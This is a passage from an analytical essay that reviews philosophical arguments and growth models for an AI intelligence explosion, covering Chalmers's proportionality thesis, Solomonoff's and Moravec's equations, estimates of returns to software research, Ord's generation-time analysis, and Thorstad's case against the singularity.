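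The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The premise would fail only if human intelligence were at or near the limit of what is possible, or of what people can build.

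The third premise contains the step missing from Good's argument, which Chalmers made explicit and named the *proportionality thesis*. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design will be at least 10% more intelligent than the best its designer could design, so each generation can repeat the gain.

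### When the gains shrink

The thesis needs to hold only for as long as it takes to reach AI++. If that means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 successive gains of 10% are enough. But if each gain is smaller than the last, the result can be very different. The table starts with a machine at level 1 and follows three patterns:

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%... | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%... |
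|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.67 | 1.21 |

In the last column, where each gain is half the one before, every machine is better than its maker but none is more than about 21% above the starting level. In the middle column, the gains shrink more slowly and there is no ceiling, but it takes over 600 generations to double the starting level. "Each machine can build a better one" is true in all three columns, so it isn't enough to produce an explosion.

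The computer scientist Drew McDermott made much the same objection, that a series of ever smaller increases may approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument rules this out because it requires each machine to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount, and an endless sequence of such increases eventually passes any level. This makes the argument valid, but its conclusion then depends on the premise that every machine can build a successor that exceeds it by that amount, which McDermott doubted.

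Chalmers supports the thesis by arguing that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. Turing's brain was not very different from an average person's, yet Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing important. This is some evidence that greater intelligence leads to better designs. But Turing's computers were not better designers than Turing, so the example doesn't show that the gain would carry over from one generation to the next.

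A teacher in an audience at Berkeley showed how easily the argument's form can mislead. If people could train a "superteacher" who surpassed all existing teachers, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion, which hardly anyone expects. A teacher who is 10% better won't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits how much pupils can learn. The case for machines is stronger because engineers can enlarge a computer, unlike a pupil's brain, but it still depends on how much each enlargement helps.

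Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper examined the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on it. Yudkowsky took a similar view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He called the key issue the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued that these returns probably diminish. How fast they can diminish without stopping runaway growth depends on the mathematical model.

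### What could stop a sound argument

All of Chalmers's premises carry the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational. People might not want to build such machines, governments might ban them, or a machine above the human level might decide that creating a successor was against its interests.

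Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely reason an explosion would not happen. When he discussed the idea with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not block the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

Shrinking gains are not a defeater in this sense. If they set in early, the third premise is false, whereas a worldwide ban would prevent superintelligence while leaving all the premises true. Chalmers kept the two apart on purpose, because if anything that prevents a singularity counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be only that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

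### The advantages of being software

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's chapter in the 2013 volume, supports the later premises differently. It lists features that a machine would have and a brain lacks, even if the two began at the same level of ability.

One advantage machines have over brains is speed. Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres a second or less, while people can move software to faster hardware. Another is size, since a computer can fill a warehouse while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Copying may matter even more. Decades of training produce one human expert, whereas a trained program can run on as many machines as its owners can afford. The copies could also share goals, which human colleagues often don't.

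Finally, people can edit software. A researcher could change one part of an artificial mind, test the result, and undo the change if it did harm. Nobody can experiment on a living brain so freely. This advantage is the most directly relevant to self-improvement, because it lets engineers work on the mind itself.

Muehlhauser and Salamon make a good case that human-level AI would not stay at that level for long. Speed and copying could enormously raise the total amount of research without any machine becoming cleverer. But these gains could run out, because once a program runs on all the available hardware, making more copies requires more chips. Editing the program helps only while there are improvements left to find.

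Hanson doesn't dispute any of this in his printed commentary. He discusses what would follow from an intelligence explosion, comparing such machines to descendants with unwelcome values, and doesn't test the argument for one. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, a short reply posted with a later reprint, points out that someone could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our "child", and that this would be no reason to treat it like one.

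Hanson mainly disagrees about where an explosion would happen. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of a "local" explosion, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and its system races ahead. Hanson doubts this is plausible. Good's argument doesn't require a local explosion, since many laboratories could improve their machines together until the machines far surpassed human intelligence.

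### Loosemore and Goertzel's seven objections

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011) try to rule out the practical obstacles one at a time. They start from a machine that can understand its own design and work as a researcher in an AI laboratory. They define an explosion as a rise from the human level to between 100 and 1,000 times that level. They set no time limit, so a rise that took a century would still count.

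Their list of possible limits comes from Anders Sandberg, with one addition of their own:

| Possible limit | Why they dismiss it |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Governments and companies would pour money into a working machine, whatever the state of the economy |
| Slow experiments | Research today is short of scientists, and more scientists would find faster ways to experiment |
| Software complexity | If the machine can't improve its software, it can still run on faster hardware |
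| Hardware | A machine that needs a supercomputer would delay only the early stages, since costs fall |
| Bandwidth | Research divides into separate tasks, and brain signals are slow enough to leave room for faster ones |
| The speed of light | Electronic signals could be 1,000 times as fast as nerve signals before delays mattered |
| Quantum effects in the brain | There is no evidence that thinking needs them, and people could build quantum computers if it did |

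In 2011 they described investment in general AI as noticeably weak, but they correctly expected a boom like that of the internet in the late 1990s.

Their answers on software, bandwidth and the speed of light all rely on faster hardware. A reader commenting on a LessWrong link to the article thought they had neglected computational complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. If each extra component in a design doubles the work of finding the best arrangement, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more components. Designers rarely need the best arrangement, so this doesn't necessarily stop progress, but a thousandfold speedup may bring much less than a thousandfold improvement.

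The objection about slow experiments is the hardest to dismiss. Suppose a research project is half thinking and half waiting for results. If the researchers think 1,000 times as fast but the experiments take as long as before, the project goes only about twice as fast. Even if waiting takes up just a tenth of the time, the speedup is less than tenfold. Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that a machine with their upper level of intelligence might produce a thousand years of science in one year, but they assume that physical experiments don't become a significant constraint.

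They defend the assumption by arguing that companies complain about the cost and shortage of good researchers, but never that natural processes are too slow. They also think it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had reached the limits of available talent and experimental speed at the same time.

The Bayesian Investor reviewer found this the most interesting chapter in the book but was not convinced. Perhaps people don't complain about nature's slowness because complaining can't speed it up. Companies may also hire researchers partly for prestige. And the coincidence may simply result from good management, because a sensible laboratory spends its next dollar on staff or equipment, whichever will help more, and so tends to run short of both at once. The reviewer still thought a thousandfold increase over a century would not be hard, but saw experiments as an important obstacle to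 an explosion that takes days or weeks. That seems right. Loosemore and Goertzel have a good reply to the claim that experiments can never go faster, but they offer little evidence that experiments could keep up with a machine's thinking.

The futurist Peter Bishop, whose reply appears with the published chapter, doubted the starting point. He argued that people don't understand the design of their own minds and might build an intelligent machine, such as a neural network, without understanding its design either. The machine might then understand itself no better. Today's leading systems are neural networks, and their builders can't fully explain how the systems reach their answers. But this is less of an obstacle than Bishop thought, because engineers regularly improve such networks by changing the training data or the learning algorithm, and a machine could do the same. Chalmers made a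 similar point in reply to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who had argued that building a superhuman mind requires complete self-knowledge.

Bishop also pointed out that the only known case of an intelligent species creating another intelligence has taken about 50,000 years. He thought further development was highly likely after that, but saw no basis for calling it explosive.

### More intelligent at what?

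All of these arguments treat intelligence as a single quantity, like weight, that one system can have more of than another. Many psychologists believe that a general factor underlies human test scores, but others regard it as a statistical artefact. Even if the factor exists in people, it need not extend to machines.

After hearing Chalmers give a talk on the argument, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper defines them by comparison with people and mice, but gives no way to measure the differences in intelligence. Loosemore and Goertzel admit that no precise measure of intelligence extends beyond the human range, and rely on the everyday meaning of the word.

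Whether the proportionality thesis holds can depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose that successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some test, so that each gain is 100%. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains are 100%, 50% and 33%. The thesis holds on the first scale but not on the second.

Chalmers answered by removing intelligence from the argument altogether. Let G be some specific ability, such as skill at AI research. Write G(x) for how much of it a system x has, and G′(x) for the highest level of G in any system that x could build. The argument then needs two assumptions:

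- People can build a system with more of this skill than they have, so G′(people) is greater than G(people).
- In the systems that follow, multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least the same factor.

If the first system people build has 1.2 times their skill, it can build one with 1.2 times its own, and so on. After 26 generations, the skill is more than 100 times the human level. This reasoning doesn't require a definition of intelligence.

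The reply works, but an explosion in skill at AI research matters to everyone else only if it brings other abilities with it, such as skill at science, persuasion or war. Chalmers calls the failure of this link a correlation obstacle. He thinks a weaker link would be enough, since a superb AI researcher with no knowledge of medicine might still be able to build a system that had it. Similarly, happiness has no obvious connection with design skill, but a good enough designer might be able to create happy systems.

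Removing intelligence from the argument also doesn't settle the choice of scale, because someone still has to measure G. But time is a natural candidate, since it has agreed units and a laboratory can record how long a given improvement takes with and without the machine's help. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure people devise will be too centred on humans, but this hardly matters here, because the measure only has to track whether machines are getting better at building machines.

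### The first premise in 2026

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Sixteen years later, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. These systems don't meet Good's definition, which requires a machine to far surpass people at every intellectual activity. But the version of the argument based on research skill requires much less, and its first assumption looks far less speculative than it did in 2010.

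It is less clear how far the systems can improve themselves. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes systems that get better at their tasks within a fixed method from systems that also get better at improving. In July it placed virtually all current systems in the first group and found that none in use had convincingly reached the second. When a language model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, they usually stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make them worse. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites the code it runs on, needs tests designed by people to determine which changes to keep.

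Zhang and colleagues connect this with von Neumann's argument that only machines above a certain level of complexity can build others more complex than themselves, a process he thought "can become explosive". They suggest that language models remain below a similar threshold because they lack full access to their own workings.

This evidence mostly concerns systems that work alone, and several of the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. In an AI company, the systems run experiments, get test results, and work with people who use the findings to train the next model. A model that can't improve its own answers by reflection may still help to build a better successor. As long as people do part of the work, they limit the speed of the cycle, but they don't stop one improvement from contributing to the next. The proportionality thesis is now the more doubtful part of the argument, and researchers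 can begin to test it by measuring how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

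## The equations of self-improvement

Arithmetic can partly answer how quickly returns can diminish before an intelligence explosion fizzles out. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, did an early version of this calculation in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He considered what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists, including making computers cheaper and faster.

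Ord gives a simplified version of the model. Suppose that computers take two years to double in speed, and that the researchers who speed them up are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the computers double in speed infinitely many times within four years.

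The sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If researchers make the easy improvements first, later doublings will take more:

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the first four doublings (years) | Time for infinitely many | Returns exponent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 2 |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years | 1.42 |
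| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | No limit | 1 |
| Four times as much | 2, 4, 8, 16 | No limit | 0 |

If each doubling of speed takes exactly twice as much work as the last, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed and growth is exponential. Anything less than twice the work leads to a singularity, although the date can be a long way off.

The last column expresses each case with the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is the machines' ability. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get shorter only when r is above 1. When r is between 0 and 1, progress speeds up in absolute terms, but the percentage growth rate falls. At r = 0, ability rises by the same amount every year, and below 0 it rises by less each year.

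Solomonoff's own model includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. A constant budget R buys more machines, and the larger community makes computing cheaper faster:

dc/dt = Rx, and d(ln x)/dt = ac.

He set a at 0.173, so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Together the equations give

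dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R,

and the squared term produces a singularity for any positive budget. With R = 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price, he put it 4.6 years away. A tenth of that budget delays it to 11.1 years, and a hundredth to 21.5.

Solomonoff expected the necessary hardware to be affordable about 40 years later, in 2025. Ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a brain, would then cost $100 million, and spending $10 million a year would lead to infinity in 11 years. He thought infinity was "a bit high" but that a hundredfold growth of the scientific community was very likely. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a series of entirely new technologies.

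### How little warning the curve can give

The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how growth would look while machines gradually took over research from people. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, so that speed V is e^W when knowledge is W. People working alone add knowledge at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1, which produces ordinary exponential growth in speed, as in Moore's law. If computers also contribute in proportion to their speed,

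dW/dt = 1 + V,

and the solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), with a singularity at t = 0.

Suppose that people alone would double computer speed every two years, but that computers also contribute to the research. Nearly nine years before the singularity, computers are only 5% faster than they would have been if people had done all the work. Two years before it, computers contribute as much to research as people do. Three and a half months before it, they are about ten times as fast as they would have been with people alone. A plot of computer speed would look exponential for most of its length.

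Moravec thought his link between knowledge and speed was "surely too optimistic", because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect, so he tried weaker links. If speed equals knowledge, W, growth is exponential. If each computer's power and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total speed is W², and the equation again produces a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) solves the equation for any exponent r. The singularity moves further into the future as r approaches 1, but disappears only when r equals 1.

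Kurzweil, who discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge, found it hard to justify any exponent above 1. His equation for computing avoids a singularity because he assumed that spending on computers grows at a fixed percentage rate, regardless of how knowledge grows. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that if greater knowledge also increased the money available for computing, Kurzweil's equations would produce a finite-time singularity. He found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and that some economists had chosen their equations specifically to rule out such growth. Whether a model produces a singularity may therefore reflect little more than its author's assumptions.

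### Two brakes on research

Most recent models take their equation from the economist Charles Jones, who designed it in 1995 to explain why more and more researchers had not produced faster and faster growth. In its usual form,

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The other two constants act as brakes.

The first factor that slows progress is duplicated effort, which the exponent λ represents. Researchers working at the same time often pursue the same idea or get in one another's way. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 52% faster instead of 100%.

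The second, β, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With β = 0.5, the percentage growth that a given group of researchers can achieve falls by about 29% each time A doubles. A fixed number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth under this equation. In Jones's original account, technology grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does.

Machines change this because better software means more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, measured by how much research work it gets from a given stock of computer chips, and let C be that stock. If machines do all the research, then L = CA, and the equation becomes

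dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

With C held constant, this becomes the familiar equation dA/dt = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. When λ is greater than β, A becomes infinite in finite time. Kremer's account of population has the same kind of feedback loop between people and ideas, with births in the role that software plays here.

In the example, doubling efficiency doubles the research force, which makes progress 52% faster, but new ideas also become harder to find, which makes it 29% slower. Together these effects raise the growth rate by 7%, so r is 1.1. Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings take about 15 times as long as the first. If β were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the growth rate would fall by 7% with every doubling, and there would be no explosion.

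Economists can't measure λ and β precisely enough to separate these cases. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho describe two analyses that pooled earlier estimates. One found that returns diminish only weakly as the stock of ideas grows, which suggests a small β. The other found that returns diminish fairly strongly as research effort increases, which suggests that λ is well below 1. Both effects could be weaker or stronger for software than for the economy as a whole.

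The value of λ could also differ between machines and people. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that two experts sharing one head would achieve more than two sharing a room. He thought people lose a great deal when they put their thoughts into words for one another, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything. Multiplying the machine's size by n might then multiply its research output by more than n, which would make λ greater than 1. This is plausible for a single integrated mind but less so for thousands of separate copies of a program, which may duplicate one another's work even more than people do, since they start with the same ideas.

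### Estimating the returns to software research

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that the returns to software research might be high enough for AI progress to accelerate without any additional chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, developed the argument into a simulation. They call their central quantity r, but it is a ratio and not the exponent r of the previous equations. It will be less confusing to call it q:

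q = λα/β.

Davidson and Houlden set the new constant α at 0.5 to account for research needing computing power for experiments as well as thought. With α included, the exponent is r = 1 + λα − β. Both q and r exceed 1 when λα exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but their values can differ greatly. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of q is 1.2. With their middle value of 0.6 for λ, this corresponds to an r of only 1.05, and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last.

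The ratio has a simple meaning: it is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Davidson and Houlden reached 1.2 by starting from data on image recognition and adjusting the figure five times:

| Step | Estimate of q |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Count gains in ability as well as efficiency | 2.8 |
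| Add improvements made after a model's main training | 4 |
| Remove the help researchers got from growing computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove easy discoveries that came from trying each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments are much larger than the gap between the final estimate and the threshold. Davidson and Houlden first doubled the estimate, a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead, with every other step unchanged, gives a final figure of about 1.0. They put the plausible range at 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both progress that soon slows down and progress that accelerates sharply.

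Their simulation begins when an AI company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that this immediately makes software progress about eight times as fast, so that software doubles every 11 days instead of every three months. q then falls steadily as the software approaches a ceiling. They estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years' worth of recent AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years' worth.

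In the middle case, the feedback loop contributes surprisingly little to the acceleration. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values and a ceiling 40 doublings away, their procedure gives a doubling time that shortens from 11 days to 10 over the first seven doublings, then lengthens again. The software doubles about 25 times in the first year, compared with 32 if it had kept doubling every 11 days. Most of the acceleration comes from the original eightfold jump, which would happen even if q were somewhat below 1. The loop matters much more towards the upper end of their range. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

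The data are also poor. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that frequent measurements of software progress are rare, with computer chess one of the exceptions. For language models, researchers have had to use substitutes. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first measured research effort by the number of published papers. This put their central estimate of λ/β above 1, with a very wide range of uncertainty. They then used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing from 2022 to 2025, and those figures give a ratio of about 0.96. (Allowing for a fixed supply of computing power would cut all their estimates to about a third.)

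Neither substitute captures all the relevant research. Language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which came largely from work on image recognition, so a count of papers about language misses part of the effort. OpenAI's payroll leaves out academics whose ideas the company uses. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would raise the estimate. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

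### Chain reactions and delayed neutrons

Before these estimates existed, Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that people who disagreed about an intelligence explosion should write down the returns they each expected on cognitive reinvestment. He returned to the nuclear chain reaction of his 2007 essay and sorted their positions by k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to.

If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each further gain, so a machine might get a return equal only to the logarithm of its effort. If it puts in 1,000 units of work, it gets 6.9 back. Adding those 6.9 units to the original 1,000 raises the next return by about 0.1 per cent, and further rounds add almost nothing. Millions of machines as clever as von Neumann would then achieve little more than one does.

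If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". Yudkowsky associated this view with Robin Hanson. In this view, the world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows at a modest exponential rate, and machines would gradually raise that rate as they joined the economy.

The "intelligence explosion" requires k to be well above 1. Yudkowsky argues for this on the grounds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Farming and science did not give people larger skulls or faster neurons, so the growth record of human societies might greatly understate what a machine could do by improving itself. He also cites human evolution, where large gains in ability don't seem to have required exponentially more selection. But evolution shows only that brains could improve at a certain rate under natural selection, which is weak evidence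 about how hard it would be for an AI system to find its own next improvement.

His account of the first nuclear reactor shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each generation takes as well as on the gain per generation, a point missing from most of the economic models. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a pile of uranium and graphite at k = 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give k = 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain per generation would have been the same, but the generations would have passed about a thousand times as quickly.

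### Generation time

Ord makes the length of a generation the centre of his 2026 analysis. He begins by dropping the assumption that progress depends on a power of ability and allowing any formula, dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for a small gain is the gain divided by the speed of progress at that level, so the total time to reach infinity is

∫ dA / f(A),

taken from the starting level upwards. If the total is finite, there is a singularity.

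If A grows at a rate of A², it reaches infinity in a finite time. At a rate of A log A, it grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. Starting from 10, and using natural logarithms, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Its number of digits grows exponentially.

Such a formula could arise if the amount of research depended on the number of AI researchers, A, and each one's productivity rose with log A because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil had suggested the same formula to Moravec for a similar reason. But among smooth equations, it falls in a very narrow range between those that give exponential growth and those that give a singularity, and if ideas became slightly harder to find, growth would leave that range. Ord admits that on its own the formula would be little more than an interesting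 footnote.

In a smooth equation, every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, an AI company has to design, train and test a model before the model can help with its successor. Ord compares this with feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps a tenth of a second long, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone.

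If ability A starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², with time in years, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If A² is instead added once a year, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite at every date. That would be true under any formula for the size of the yearly steps, because only finitely many steps have happened by any date and each adds a finite amount.

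A singularity therefore needs infinitely many steps in a finite time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times. Ord's theorem states that there is a singularity if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- the sum of all the generation times is finite
- ability grows beyond every limit as the generations continue

The first condition requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total to be finite. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. If it takes 1/n² years, infinitely many generations fit into about 20 months.

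Larger gains in ability can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord compares two extreme cases. In the first, each generation multiplies ability, A, by 2^A, but generation times shrink only as 1/n, so there is no singularity. In the second, the nth generation adds just 1/n to ability, but generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01, so there is a singularity.

These cases also show that we can't judge which process is more dangerous from a theorem about what happens at infinity alone. The process with the singularity needs more than 12,000 generations to add 10 to its starting level, while the one without it overtakes every ordinary exponential within a few generations. Anyone living through both would find the second much more alarming.

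Focusing on how long each loop of self-improvement takes is useful because people can measure it. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that gives it tools and memory. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips can take decades. Ord thinks the quick loops cover too little of the process to continue for long on their own, and that every loop has some minimum length.

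If no doubling in the simple version of Solomonoff's model can take less than three months, the first four still take two years, one year, six months and three months. After three years and nine months, the machines are 16 times as fast as at the start. Every later doubling takes three months, so speed grows by a factor of 16 each year rather than reaching infinity at year four. The machines are 512 times as fast after five years, and more than 500 million times as fast after ten. If the minimum were one year, they would be 512 times as fast after ten years.

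Ord expects a real explosion to go through similar phases. At first, human research produces exponential growth. As machines take over, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, if each generation still improves ability by the same percentage. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens. Eth and Davidson had considered a version in which AI systems keep shortening their successors' training, and also did not expect training time to shrink forever.

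An accelerating growth rate therefore does not show that a singularity is coming. If some measure of ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would reach about 310 times its starting level after a year but would still be finite at every later date. No set of measurements over a limited range can settle whether growth will run away, because the answer depends on how f(A) behaves at levels nobody has reached. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models. This seems sensible, because a company can record how long a cycle takes much more easily than anyone can estimate an exponent to within a tenth.

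### What the equations leave out

Most of these models of an intelligence explosion describe a growing number of equally intelligent workers. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of a system on the same chips. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, would arguably change very little. Davidson and Houlden try to include gains in intelligence by converting them into an equivalent number of extra copies, but nobody knows the right conversion rate. Ord regards the efficiency models as something like a lower bound, since an AI system could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

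Jones's equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it allows any amount of progress in five minutes, even though some experiments have to finish before others can begin. This hardly matters for the whole economy, because the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. In a software explosion, that number could grow a thousandfold in a few years, far outside the conditions Jones designed the equation for and economists have tested it under. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current level of software limits the progress that additional researchers can make, but its constants are even harder to estimate.

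The equations almost entirely leave out people and institutions. Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses to understand a new system, test its safety or assess the legal risks. Sandberg reports a similar complaint, that the models of Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil ignore competition between firms and the difficulty of coordinating large projects. If each new system needed a month of safety testing, each generation would take at least a month, however fast the machines worked.

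All the equations also use a single quantity, A, both for what a system can do and for how well it improves its successor. If Zhang and colleagues are right that current systems get better at their tasks but not at improving, ability can rise without speeding up further progress. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) add, in their survey of self-improving AI systems, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that a run of better systems does not show that the mechanism producing them has improved. To find out, researchers would have to give an old mechanism and a new one the same starting system and resources, then compare the successors.

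## Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits

The same equations can produce an explosion or a fizzle, depending on constants that nobody has measured well. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that people should put little confidence in an explosion until its supporters produce much stronger evidence. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will rise at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

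Many things grow quickly for a while, so the hard part is showing that growth in machine intelligence would last. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that it would. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow a whole process, physical resources run out, and large improvements in hardware have produced much smaller gains in performance.

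The first of these is a rule about who has to supply the evidence. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) put the burden in the same place. Its author suspected that designing machines is like playing chess, where additional computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, a rise in intelligence from 10 to 1,000 only triples the speed, and growth is barely faster than linear.

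The burden of proof depends on the comparison. Compared with the record of most technologies, decades of acceleration look very unlikely. But world population growth accelerated for most of recorded history because more people produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people, and machine researchers might restore that loop. The burden is also lighter for smaller claims. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, and ten years of progress in one year might go no further than that.

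### Eighteen times the effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence that finding new ideas takes more and more research effort. It compares the rate of progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

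Thorstad adds examples from medicine and farming. Each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. These figures somewhat exaggerate the diminishing returns, because regulators began to demand larger and more expensive trials. In agriculture, rich countries spent over 60% more on research in 1991 than in 1971, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

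He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines doesn't help, because the remaining problems are hard no matter who works on them.

Ideas do get harder to find, but progress also depends on how many researchers are looking for them. Better chips did not produce more chip engineers, so companies had to hire them from a growing and better educated population, and no country can multiply its researchers by 18 every few decades for long. If the researchers are programs running on the chips, each improvement in the chips adds to the workforce.

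At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If the research force had also doubled each time, it would have had twice the labour for 14% more work, and each doubling would have taken little more than half as long as the last. Thorstad's own example of diminishing returns is therefore compatible with an explosion.

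Other fields look much worse. Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady, while technology improves by only about a fifth in that time. If the number of machine researchers rose in step with technology, research effort would also increase by only a fifth, and growth would slow.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this comparison into a test. They add up two effects of a 1% improvement in AI software on further software progress. The first is the direct effect, which includes ideas getting harder to find. The second comes from the more capable AI systems that better software makes possible, which help with the research. If the two effects together make software progress more than 1% faster, growth accelerates without outside help.

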